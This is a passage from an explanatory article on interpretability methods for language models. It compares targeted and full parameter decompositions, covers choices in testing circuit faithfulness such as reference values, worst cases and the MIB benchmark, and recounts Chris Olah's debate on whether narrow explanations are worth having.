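| | Targeted decomposition | Full decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Text used for scoring | CSS | General Pile text |
| Components needed per position | 89.6 | 205 |
| KL divergence under adversarial ablation (nats) | 0.45 | 0.57 at the end of training, 0.93 in evaluation |

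Bushnaq and colleagues measured their figures on the whole Pile, and Vigouroux and Sharkey don't report running the full decomposition on CSS. CSS is repetitive, so a model may need fewer mechanisms for it, and the full decomposition might also score better there. The adversary also has fewer options in the targeted version. It can weaken about 1,500 unneeded components and 24 catch-alls, one per matrix, whereas in the full decomposition it can weaken any combination of almost 9,800 unneeded components. The comparison shows that a run using less compute can give a decomposition of similar quality on its own target. Showing that this decomposition is more accurate would require scoring both on the same CSS with the same adversary.

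Next, Vigouroux and Sharkey built a model from the 1,638 components alone, with every catch-all switched off. Its KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6 nats on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried, including English. It mostly predicted "the" on English and "count" on Python.

The good result on CSS is close to what the decomposition was trained for, because its training included an added loss that keeps all the components on and Δ off. Still, the test files came from a different collection of code. Some of the examples from that collection contain comments, unlike the target data, so comments may account for part of the 0.6.

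The failure on other languages shows that the components are far from a general language model. It doesn't mean that they are used only for CSS. Many of them are also active on other text, so the researchers couldn't erase CSS from the original model by removing all 1,638. They looked instead for components that are often active on CSS but rarely on the Pile as a whole, and describe three in detail:

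- one that helps predict a hyphen after a keyword
- one that helps predict units such as "px" or "%" after a number
- one that is active on indentation in CSS but not on indentation in Python

Removing any of these components from the original model made its CSS predictions worse and did not change its predictions for other languages. The hyphen component was also active in some HTML and Python files, but only on snippets of CSS. So some parts found on narrow data have a narrow role in the whole model, but it took broad data to tell which ones. Because the researchers removed the components one at a time, we don't know whether erasing CSS as a whole would have side effects.

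Targeting may be less necessary for models of this size than it first seemed. The four-layer model was the largest with a full decomposition when Vigouroux and Sharkey did their work. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues reported decomposing all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 442,368 components, in addition to the single matrices described earlier. GPT-2 small is about as large as the 12-layer model in the Python experiment. But Cao and colleagues' method doesn't require the components to withstand ablation in any combination, so it isn't a direct replacement.

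### Seventy-seven components or 1,708

The breadth of the target data also changes what counts as one component. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 components when they decomposed the four-layer model on the two Python prompts, but the same prompts activate 1,708 components in the full decomposition of that model.

Most of this difference follows from the size of the target. The two prompts produce at most five vectors at each matrix, so five components per matrix, one for each vector, are enough to give the right outputs. The model has 24 decomposed matrices, so 120 components could perfectly reproduce its outputs on both prompts. We should therefore not expect a method that looks for the fewest components to find 1,708.

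What it finds instead are mergers. Two components with read directions v₁ and v₂ together write

u₁(v₁ᵀx) + u₂(v₂ᵀx)

Suppose the component u₁v₁ᵀ responds to import statements and u₂v₂ᵀ responds to the names of software libraries. Both are active in both prompts, and if v₁ᵀx is always 2 and v₂ᵀx is always 3 there, their outputs always sum to 2u₁ + 3u₂. A single component that writes in that direction can replace them on these prompts. In general text, libraries come up in ordinary sentences and import statements name other things, so a full decomposition needs two components. The non-target batch in the targeted method doesn't force it to separate the two, because the merged component and Δ still add up to the original matrix whenever both are fully on.

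A merged component misleads in a different way from the −5. It accurately describes what the matrix does on the prompts, and removing it doesn't affect how the model handles general text, but it hides the fact that the model uses separate mechanisms, each of which may have other uses. Vigouroux and Sharkey advise choosing target data that separates the components of interest while activating as few others as possible. In the invented example, adding prompts that mention a library outside an import statement would probably be enough. To choose such data, researchers need some idea in advance of which mechanisms might merge.

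The 77 components seem fairly stable. When the researchers decomposed the model on each prompt separately, they found strong matches for 69 of the 77. Of these, 18 matched only components from the "numpy" run, 19 matched only components from the "pandas" run, and 32 appeared to serve both prompts. When they repeated the joint run with a different random seed, the read directions in particular were highly similar, which they contrast with the full decomposition's average similarity of about 0.5.

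Some of that agreement may come from the narrow target. If training confines the read directions to the five or fewer dimensions that the prompts span, two unrelated directions will have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.45, compared with 0.04 in the full 768 dimensions. The baseline uses untrained random components, which aren't confined this way.

The write directions in the query and key matrices agreed less well. Vigouroux and Sharkey think these may drift during training. If queries and keys rotate by the same amount, they still match, so the attention head's behaviour doesn't change. The adversary should discourage this drift, because it can mix a decomposed key matrix with the original query matrix, but some seems to remain.

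### Backups hidden in the catch-all

Networks sometimes have two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone. A decomposition that minimises the number of needed components tends to keep one and mark the other as unneeded. In the targeted method, the second goes into Δ, where nobody examines it. The adversary can't expose it either, since the output stays the same whether the backup is on or off. Someone trying to remove a fact from a model could therefore delete every component found for it and still leave a working copy. The full decomposition has the same weakness, but the backup might appear among its individual components.

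Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a rough test for hidden backups. They remove a component from the full model and measure how much the KL divergence rises, then do the same in a circuit that contains only the active components. If the rise is 0.02 nats in the full model and 0.8 in the circuit, something outside the circuit must have compensated for the removed component. They flag a component if the rise is below 0.1 in the full model and above 0.2 in the circuit.

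To check the test, they trained a small transformer to copy a number, and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training so that each layer learned to copy the number on its own. The decomposition missed many of the attention components, and the test flagged many of the ones the decomposition had found as having a backup in Δ. On the Python prompts in the 12-layer model, the test gave no sign that the decomposition had missed any mechanisms. On CSS, it gave preliminary evidence that Δ contains some missed mechanisms.

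The test applies to only a small fraction of components. It works only if the backup compensates almost completely. In the Python experiment, removing a component often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit, which makes the two results hard to compare. The researchers say the question is far from settled and warn that models much larger than their 12-layer one may bring new problems.

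## Which data should a faithfulness test use?

The scores of the targeted CSS decomposition and the full one are not directly comparable because they come from different text. A score also depends on whether researchers keep prompts that the model gets wrong, which positions and tokens they score, which inputs supply the reference values, and whether they report an average or the worst cases.

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices. They then tried different choices on the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that this circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. If Wang and colleagues had used one of those methods, they might have lost confidence in the circuit or included different connections.

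### Which prompts, and what about the model's mistakes?

Prompts for the indirect-object task can name the recipient first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") or second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored consistently higher when the recipient came second, so its average score depends on the proportion of each order in the test data.

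A change of vocabulary can matter much more. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. Each example pairs a sentence with a label, as in "The omelet was folded over melted cheese -> foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. Gao and Gao found a circuit using made-up labels like "foo" and "bar", then tested it with meaningful labels like "animal" and "food". The circuit then preserved only a quarter to a half of the examples' effect on which label the model prefers. In one of the models, Qwen3-4B, a further search found 110 more attention heads that matter when the label is a real word.

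Some tests leave out the prompts that the model gets wrong. In one track of their benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model wrongly answers either the original prompt or an altered version used in the test. Gemma-2 2B gets 74% of the benchmark's addition problems right, so this removes about a quarter of them or more.

Testing only on prompts the model gets right is suitable for studying how it reaches right answers, but it can overstate how well a circuit matches the model's overall behavior. Suppose a model gets 740 of 1,000 prompts right. If a circuit gives the model's answer on 95% of those and on 30% of the other 260, it agrees with the model on 781 prompts, or 78%. On the filtered data, the score would be 95%. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the prompts the model gets wrong and scoring them separately.

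### Which positions and answer tokens?

Gao and Gao ablate heads only at the last position of the prompt, the final arrow. The full model still runs at every earlier position, where it processes the examples and stores the necessary information about each label. The researchers say that the test covers only how the model reads out that stored information. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those of a circuit that must perform the whole task without the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues saw a similar effect on the indirect-object task, where scores were consistently lower when they ablated at every position instead of only at those the circuit specifies.

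The choice of answer tokens can hide even larger differences. The 87% for the indirect-object circuit is based on only two names. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that the same circuit's KL divergence over the whole vocabulary averaged 5.15 nats. Uniform guessing would give at most 10.8 nats. The two studies also used different reference values, so the measure isn't the only reason for the contrast.

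Checking only the most likely token can be just as misleading. The same researchers tested a circuit for naming a later year, as in the prompt about the war. In its ten worst cases out of a million, the divergence was above 4.9 nats, yet the circuit's most likely token always matched the model's.

KL divergence isn't necessarily better, though, because it also penalises a circuit for failing to do things that nobody claimed it does, such as deciding that the next word should be a name at all. It makes sense to report it alongside the logit difference, since a large gap between the two shows that much of the prediction lies outside the claim.

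### Where should the reference values come from?

Gao and Gao give the clearest recent evidence that the choice of reference values can decide the result. They kept the heads they had named in Qwen3-4B and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow with a reference value. They then measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Each cell in the table gives two margins, the first for rare made-up words like "zorp" and the second for labels like "foo". The replacements in the second column are averages over natural text, and those in the third come from another prompt of the same task with the same pair of labels.

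| Heads kept | Average over natural text | Another prompt from the task |
|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 1.13 / 0.55 | 1.14 / 0.55 |
| Named heads | −0.79 / −0.88 | 0.67 / 0.27 |
| About as many random heads | −0.83 / −0.79 | 0.16 / −0.10 |
| None | −0.82 / −0.81 | 0.19 / −0.14 |

The named heads did clearly better than random heads or no heads with matched replacements, but no better than either with natural-text averages. Under the usual formula for f, switching from natural-text averages to matched replacements raised their score from about 0.02 to 0.51 for the rare words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for the other labels. Averages over matched prompts gave slightly higher margins than matched replacements, 0.88 and 0.33.

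The named set had 67 heads in the first test and 79 in the second, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But extra heads can't explain the bottom row, where the circuit is empty in both tests and the margin still moves by 1.01 and 0.67 nats.

Gao and Gao explain that the natural-text average is 2.5 times further from a head's actual output than the task average is. Replacing about a thousand heads with their natural-text averages gives the model's later layers inputs unlike any they have received before. Another possibility is that the named heads lack something, such as whatever causes the model to answer with a label, and that matched replacements supply it. The first test can't distinguish these explanations, because it gives nearly the same score to every set of heads.

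Matched replacements can also leak the answer, as the researchers found in their own experiment. Their dataset lists each prompt several times in a row, once for each pair of labels. At first, they took replacements from the next prompt in the list, which had the same sentences and the same underlying answer with different labels, so the ablated heads could still help. With labels like "foo", the margin was 0.49 nats above the intact model's, but 0.28 nats below it after they fixed the mistake. With real words as labels, the next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the same mistake gave the model evidence for the wrong answer.

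Adding the 110 heads for real words gave them a circuit of 189 heads, with margins 1.26 and 0.89 nats above the intact model's. They call this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But if overshoot counts as an error, it is further from the model than the 79-head version, whose margins were 0.47 and 0.28 nats too low. The larger circuit leaves out many heads that work against the label being copied, so it lacks part of what the model does.

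The right circuit can depend on the reference value even when researchers know the algorithm in advance. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. This connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, but not when its value is replaced with the value from another input. They also found that, on the indirect-object task, the circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged the reference values over more prompts.

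### Averages and worst cases

Researchers can average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, and the results can differ widely. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.2 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.1 / 2.25, or 93%. Dividing first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit when they divided first.

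They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, at least partly because their denominators were tiny. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits. Besides the circuits for indirect objects and later years, they tested one that predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function (the docstring task). For each circuit, they combined 1,000 test prompts with 1,000 prompts that supplied replacement activations, which gave a million pairs. These are the KL divergences in nats:

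| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst inputs were often informative. For the indirect-object circuit, they tended to involve a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. The dataset had only eight possible objects, so others might cause failures too. The later-year circuit did worst when the year in the prompt was near the end of the century and the replacement came from a prompt with a year near the start. A large divergence is unsurprising there, because few answers are valid for the first prompt and almost all are valid for the second.

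Seven of the ten worst docstring cases shared the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". In those cases, the circuit predicted "file", although the test prompt didn't contain it. So the data used for the reference values can also produce the worst case, even if the test prompt is ordinary.

The averages are high partly because the researchers paired test and replacement prompts freely. In the original dataset for the indirect-object task, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the names, while here they could also differ in the place and the object. The test is also less adversarial than the paper's title suggests, since it takes the worst cases from a random sample. Prompts designed to break the circuits could produce worse results.

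A percentile is easier to estimate than a maximum, which tends to rise as the sample grows. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the sixth-largest of 1,049 independent samples gives an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. On average, about ten of the samples lie above the true 99th percentile. The bound fails only if five or fewer do, which has a probability of about 5%. Their million pairs contain only 1,000 separate test prompts, so for this purpose they count as roughly 1,000 samples.

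The researchers also proposed using worst cases when searching for circuits. Parameter decompositions have since been trained with an adversary, but it chooses which components to ablate rather than which inputs to test. MIB, which appeared the year after the proposal, still scores circuits by their average over prompts.

### Better than a random circuit?

A score of 0.6 is impressive only if an arbitrary circuit would score much lower. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn this into a statistical test. Let F be the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the model's, so that lower is better. The test starts from the assumption that the candidate C* beats less than a share q of random circuits C_r:

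P( F(C*) < F(C_r) ) < q

Researchers then draw random circuits and count how many the candidate beats. If q is 0.9 and they draw 100, a borderline candidate would beat 90 on average, and 96 or more only about 2% of the time. Beating 96 is therefore good evidence that the candidate is in the top tenth.

The result depends on which random circuits researchers use. These should be at least as large as the circuit being tested, because a larger circuit keeps more of the model and will usually score better. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test, comparing their circuits with random ones of up to 60% of the model's size. Gao and Gao drew their random heads from the same layers as the named ones, which rules out the possibility that any heads at that depth would give the same result.

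Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests that don't compare the circuit with random ones. The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. When the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits built into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found in trained transformers, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed two tests, the docstring circuit passed only the test for unnecessary connections, and the circuits for identifying indirect objects and predicting later years passed none.

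Shi and colleagues still describe the four discovered circuits as far from random. The two findings are compatible, because a circuit can outperform nearly every random circuit and still be a poor copy of the model. Random circuits are also easy to outperform because nobody has optimised them for the task. Drori's nonsense task is a better control for that, because it uses the same search to try to fit a rule that we would not expect the model to follow.

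### What wider inputs can't settle

Even testing a circuit on every possible input can fail to single out the right one. In 2026, researchers studied a network small enough that they could check every possible subcircuit. It has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several quite different subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs.

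The researchers then tested a wider range of inputs. When they added noise, every subcircuit sometimes disagreed with the network, but the two best still performed too similarly to rank. One matched the network's 0-or-1 answers slightly more often, while the other seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely on one of the inputs. Multiplying the inputs, so that (0, 1) became (0, 10), took them far outside the training data but still didn't show which of the two was better.

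They repeated the tests on a second network, trained with almost no noise. This time the subcircuits' scores differed, but the rankings conflicted, with one subcircuit coping better with noise and another doing better on inputs far from the training data. With so little noise, training had barely constrained the network's behavior away from the four original inputs, so a subcircuit's agreement with the network there was weak evidence of how the network computes XOR.

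Next, they changed the values of individual neurons and checked whether the network and the subcircuit responded in the same way. When they changed neurons found in both, keeping the values in the normal range, one of the first network's two leading subcircuits matched the network slightly more closely than the other. More extreme values didn't help tell the subcircuits apart, because the neurons' outputs level off and most subcircuits passed. Changing neurons outside the subcircuit should not affect the answer. It had little effect when the values were normal, but every subcircuit failed when they were extreme.

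Interventions therefore favoured one candidate where outputs alone had not, but the researchers thought the margin too small to be conclusive. Interventions also raise the question of data again, because someone has to choose the range of values. A value that no input produces may show only how the network behaves in a state it never enters. A result from a four-neuron network proves little about language models, but matching outputs didn't identify a single circuit even in this very easy case.

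### What MIB fixes

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to remove many of these choices. Its circuit track tests every method on the same tasks and models, with the same split into training, validation and test data and the same altered prompt for each test prompt. It always measures the logit difference, and it evaluates circuits of ten sizes from each method, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. A private test set for the indirect-object task uses names and objects that aren't in the public data. The track also includes random circuits as a check.

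One of the two main scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across sizes:

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the method's circuit with a fraction k of the connections, and 0 is the best score. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75 and one of the better methods, EAP-IG, scores 0.03.

Both numbers depend heavily on large circuits. If f is 0 at every size up to half of the model and 1 for the whole model, the score is 0.75. If f is 0 up to 5% of the connections and 1 from 10% onwards, the score is only about 0.07. A method could therefore score fairly well even if every circuit small enough for a person to study recovered nothing.

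Fixing the altered prompts also favours methods that search with the same kind of replacement. EAP, for example, scores 0.03 on this task when it searches with altered prompts and 0.28 when it searches with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because searching with altered prompts more closely resembles the test. The difference in scores doesn't show that averages lead to worse explanations in general.

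MIB's four tasks cover indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The science questions are the most realistic, but none of the tasks measures prediction on ordinary text. The researchers warn that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to progress that holds only on narrow distributions, and they chose two of the four because hardly anyone had studied them. A high rank is good evidence that a method works on these tasks, but it doesn't replace testing a particular circuit on the kind of text it will be used on.

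### A test plan for one circuit

No established standard covers all these choices. The following plan draws on the methods and failures described so far, using a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small as the example. The numbers of prompts are suggestions.

Before testing, the researchers write down their claim, for instance that a particular set of heads determines which of two names comes next, and fix the reference values, the scored positions and the order of averaging. They report each circuit's score next to the scores of the empty circuit and 100 random circuits with as many heads in each layer as the circuit being tested.

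| Step | Data | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery set | 600 prompts with both name orders, including the model's mistakes | f, circuit size, and the size of the circuit that the same search finds for a nonsense rule |
| 2. Held-out prompts | 1,049 prompts with new names, places and objects | f, average KL divergence, its sixth-largest value, and separate scores for the model's mistakes |
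| 3. Reworded prompts | Letters for names, a third person, an extra sentence | The lowest f of any version, and the shortfall from that version's own circuit, with its noise floor |
| 4. Related tasks | Choosing a pronoun, continuing a repeated list of names | f on each task, and the KL divergence when only the circuit is removed from the full model |
| 5. General text by slice | 10 million tokens of OpenWebText | Both KL divergences (circuit alone, and model without the circuit) for each slice, with the slice's share of the text |
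| 6. Adversarial inputs | Natural sentences that a search selects for high KL divergence | The largest divergence, the number of sentences tried, and the ten worst inputs in full |

At steps 4 and 5, the circuit alone will usually do badly, like the invented circuit that recovered 10% on general text. That doesn't refute a claim about choosing between two names. Removing the circuit from the full model is often more informative in these steps, because it shows what else the same heads do. If the circuit includes head 10.7, for example, removing it should worsen predictions wherever the model is about to repeat a word by mistake.

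The slices should include text in which a name occurs twice, text in which some other word occurs twice, computer code and everything else. It's also worth adding a slice for the tokens on which the circuit's heads have the most effect, since people may not guess the right categories. A slice that makes up one token in 1,000 will have about 10,000 tokens in a sample of 10 million, but only 100 in a sample of 100,000.

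For step 6, a search could swap one word at a time and keep each change that increases the divergence, as long as the sentence still sounds natural. The worst of many thousands of sentences may be a fluke or the result of an odd replacement prompt. If the worst cases seem to share a theme, such as romantic gifts, the researchers should write a few hundred new prompts on that theme and test them with several replacement prompts.

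Comparing outputs alone may not distinguish rival circuits, so the researchers should also intervene at steps 2 to 5. In both the circuit and the full model, they can set one head at a time to a value it takes on other inputs from the same step. They can then report how closely the resulting changes in output agree.

If researchers repair the circuit after any of these steps, the data that prompted the repair become part of the discovery set, and later tests need new inputs.

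## Is an explanation that holds only on a narrow distribution worth having?

Researchers disagree about how much an explanation is worth if it holds on only one kind of input. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, was the strongest critic of narrow explanations in a debate in the comments under a 2023 post on one-layer transformers. He had co-written the paper that the post criticised.

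That paper dealt with transformers that have one layer of attention heads and no MLPs. Olah and his co-authors described such a model as a collection of bigrams (which token tends to follow the current one) and skip-trigrams, which link an earlier token and the current token to the next one. For instance, if "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", the model raises the logit of "mind". They wrote that researchers could read these rules from the weights without running the model.

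The post's author objected that a head has a fixed amount of attention to share out, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. The author's example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. After Q, the model has to choose between T and F. Let s(X) be the amount by which an earlier letter X favours T over F. Skip-trigrams simply add up, so they would have to satisfy

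s(A) + s(C) > 0 and s(B) + s(D) > 0

s(A) + s(D) < 0 and s(B) + s(C) < 0

Adding the two inequalities on either line gives the same total, s(A) + s(B) + s(C) + s(D), which can't be both positive and negative. A constant preference for T or F after Q wouldn't help, because it would add the same amount to both totals. So no set of skip-trigrams can do the task, but two attention heads can:

| Head | Attends to this letter if it is present, and writes nothing | Otherwise, what it writes after C | Otherwise, what it writes after D |
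|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | T | F |
| Second | A | F | T |

Someone who listed the rules in the weights would find that C favours T in one head and F in the other, and might conclude that the model can't do the task. But the list leaves out the competition for attention, which determines which head acts.

The author suggested that something similar could happen in a real language model. A head might predict nouns related to those in a news article, but turn off in Python code by attending to keywords and outputting nothing. This thought experiment led the author to doubt that anyone will understand models without reference to their inputs.

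### Two ways to describe the same proteins

Olah liked the example and agreed that researchers should make some use of data. Watching a program run helps anyone trying to reverse-engineer it. But he distinguished between using data to find an explanation and accepting one that holds only on those data.

He compared attention heads with proteins that compete to bind to something. A global account lists how strongly each protein binds and includes the rule that a strong binder keeps out a weaker one. An on-distribution account lists only which proteins block which others in practice.

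Suppose that proteins X, Y and Z have binding strengths of 9, 5 and 2, and that X is present in every cell the researchers study. Their on-distribution account is "X blocks Y and Z", which gives no prediction for a cell without X. If they knew the binding strengths, they could predict that Y would block Z in that cell, and could work out which proteins block which in any other mixture. They can't recover the strengths from the blocks they observed.

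The on-distribution account is often shorter, and it can separate useful behaviour from accidents. Take an attention head that raises the model's score for "mind" after "keep … in" and for "bay" after "keep … at". The head copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it also raises the score for "bay" after "keep … in". A global account would list this last effect alongside the other two. Researchers can call it a mistake only by comparing it with how people write. They could then leave it out, but the simpler account might fail on other text.

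Olah mainly wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike the ones researchers have studied, so he worries more about explanations that fail on such inputs than about global explanations with gaps. He reluctantly accepts that some parts of an explanation may rest on the whole training distribution, provided there is a convincing theoretical argument that this covers everything. This demanding condition applies to broad decompositions too, because one that scores well on held-out text from the Pile may still fail on prompts unlike anything in the Pile.

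### What happened to the arithmetic story

Olah also gave an example from his own work in Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as inputs. He soon found interesting patterns and the beginnings of an explanation. When he went back to the full training distribution, the explanation no longer held. All the components he thought he understood were also doing other things, which were often their main function.

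He called this a "very casual investigation" and didn't say which models or components he had studied or give any measurements, so it is weak evidence about how often narrow explanations fail. He may also have been right about arithmetic, since the components could have done what he thought on sums and something else on other text. He complained that the partial explanation had misled him about the components in general, which is a different failure from being incomplete.

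In another comment, he described two ways in which a label can be wrong. The label might describe one function too narrowly, as when a neuron labelled as a golden retriever detector turns out to detect floppy ears, which several breeds have. Or a neuron labelled as detecting numbers divisible by seven might turn out to respond mostly, and more strongly, to unrelated things. Head 10.7 is more like the first neuron, since copy suppression covers its role in the name task too. In the arithmetic case, Olah suspected superposition, which would make it more like the second.

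The post's author replied that some of Olah's own results might be narrow in the same way. Olah and his co-authors had described induction heads by how they continue repeated sequences, although the same heads also do other things. The author conceded that repetition is far more common in text than the indirect-object task. Olah answered that induction is at least the primary role of most of these heads. He based this on looking at their behaviour on many random pieces of text, which he admitted was not very rigorous.

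So even Olah doesn't ask for an account of everything a part does. If a head mainly does one job, he expects its other jobs to interfere only mildly, and a simple description will still be useful. But for the arithmetic components, the job he had studied was often the minor one.

### Would a toy model do as well?

A commenter who worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wondered whether studying a real model on a narrow task was any better than training a small model on that task and interpreting that. The commenter leaned towards using the small model by default.

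The commenter's example was the indirect-object task. After skimming somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of OpenWebText, the commenter thought the exact task was not very central to ordinary text. Training put little pressure on GPT-2 small to become good at it in particular, so the model's solution may be a by-product of mechanisms for something else.

Olah said he might prefer the toy model. Researchers can study it on everything it was trained to do, so there is no wider distribution on which hidden functions might appear. The model may also have enough spare capacity to avoid superposition. If it does use superposition, the extra features should show up as behaviour the explanation doesn't account for. But he added that researchers may learn little about real models from it, partly because it avoids the superposition that makes them difficult to explain.

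Researchers have to test case by case how much they can learn about ordinary models from a simpler one. The list-closing circuit from a sparse model did predict errors in ordinary models, but researchers could only know that by running those models.

A toy model also can't answer questions about one particular network. The Redwood commenter gave the example of a model that behaves strangely on a narrow set of inputs. Researchers who want to know why have to examine that model. The commenter thought the answer would probably have to mention how the model behaves more broadly, since a mechanism that causes odd behaviour on a few prompts may exist because it is useful on many others.

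### What narrow explanations are for

The most obvious advantage of narrow work is that it takes less computation. The targeted decomposition of CSS used about 7% as much as the full one. Vigouroux and Sharkey also see a risk in going straight to full decompositions. Reaching the largest language models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows the true mechanisms in those models, so researchers would have nothing to check their engineering against. Targeted runs let them try ideas faster and study larger models sooner. The findings could also help them tune a later full decomposition. For instance, if a targeted run reliably finds a certain mechanism, a full run that misses it probably has a problem.

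Targeted decomposition needs only a set of inputs, whereas a circuit search also needs a measure of success. With targeted decomposition, researchers choose the prompts but not the task, then work out from the components what the network is doing. This removes one source of bias, but the choice of prompts can still mislead them, for example by causing the decomposition to merge separate mechanisms into one component.

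Vigouroux and Sharkey mainly want to use explanations to locate behaviours and to remove or edit knowledge. A narrow explanation may be exactly what these uses require. Someone who wants a model to forget one fact doesn't need to know how it writes poetry, but does need to know that the edit hasn't made its poetry worse, because the edit changes weights that the model may use everywhere. When Vigouroux and Sharkey edited the "np" and "pd" completions, they used a narrow explanation but checked for side effects on general text.

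Narrow data can also be the only practical way to see a rare behaviour. The dictionary trained on the Pile, for instance, had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, so a researcher who used only broad data might miss a behaviour that matters for safety. Broad data therefore can't simply replace narrow data. Olah's concern still applies, though, because a refusal feature found on one set of chat prompts could fail on a new kind of jailbreak.

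Bushnaq and colleagues share Olah's interest in unfamiliar inputs and give another reason why some explanations may not hold on such inputs. A transcoder approximates part of the network with a different kind of function. The two can agree closely on the inputs used to fit the transcoder and diverge elsewhere. Similarly, the line 2x − 1 is within 0.01 of the curve x² for every x from 0.9 to 1.1, but at x = 3 the line gives 5 and the curve gives 9.

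They argue that this makes it hard to predict how a network will behave on a new distribution, or to know which weights to change to edit it. Their own components avoid this problem because, together with the leftover, they sum to the network's actual weights. The explanation can still fail on new data, though, because the predictions of which components are needed and the labels researchers give them are both based on the Pile.

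### Three claims and the tests they need

Much of the disagreement is about what a narrow result is supposed to show. Researchers may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Inputs for the test | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| These parts suffice here | 26 heads are enough to choose between two names | New prompts of the same kind | Ablate the other parts, and compare the result with the full network |
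| This is what the parts do | Head 10.7 lowers the logit of words that earlier layers are about to repeat by mistake | Broad text | Record when the parts matter in the intact network, and how much of their effect the description explains |
| The account predicts new behaviour | The model will treat very long nested lists as flat | Inputs unlike those used to find the explanation | Write down the prediction, then run the intact network |

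Narrow data are suited to testing whether a circuit suffices for a task, but passing this test shows only that the circuit can perform the task when researchers replace the rest of the network in a particular way. Other circuits may perform it equally well, as several did in the tiny XOR network, so researchers can't conclude that the network normally relies on this one.

Researchers should test a claim about what a part does on broad text unless they explicitly limit the claim to the task. One way to measure how much of the part's effect the task covers is to remove the part from the full network and see how much of the total effect falls on inputs like those in the task. Suppose that removing a head causes a total KL divergence of 1,000 nats over a large sample of text, and only 30 of those nats fall on sentences that contain arithmetic. "This head does arithmetic" then describes only 3%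 of the head's effect, so it could be a bad label for the head even if it is accurate for sums.

Testing an explanation by prediction requires new inputs on which it could plausibly be wrong. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the model's choice between two tokens on 45 of 50 new prompts, but a crude rule, such as "choose the more common word", gets 43 right. If the two disagree on only ten prompts, the explanation was right on six of them and the rule on four, so the explanation did hardly better than a coin toss where they differed. Researchers would learn more from 50 prompts on which the two give different answers.

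Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. Many of Drori's pronoun circuits were sufficient on the kind of prompt used to find them but failed on a small variation. The list-closing circuit predicted new errors even though it wasn't fully faithful. A correct description of a part can also lead to a wrong prediction about what happens when researchers remove it, because other parts may compensate.

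A person who wants to delete a memorised phrase can mostly do without the third claim. They need to find parts whose removal deletes the phrase, and to check on broad text that little else changes. Olah's question about safety depends on prediction, which is where a narrow score helps least. Testing more predictions on more unusual inputs would give better evidence, but researchers can only test the kinds of input they think of. Going beyond those would take the sort of theoretical argument Olah asks for, and none of the decompositions described so far comes with one.
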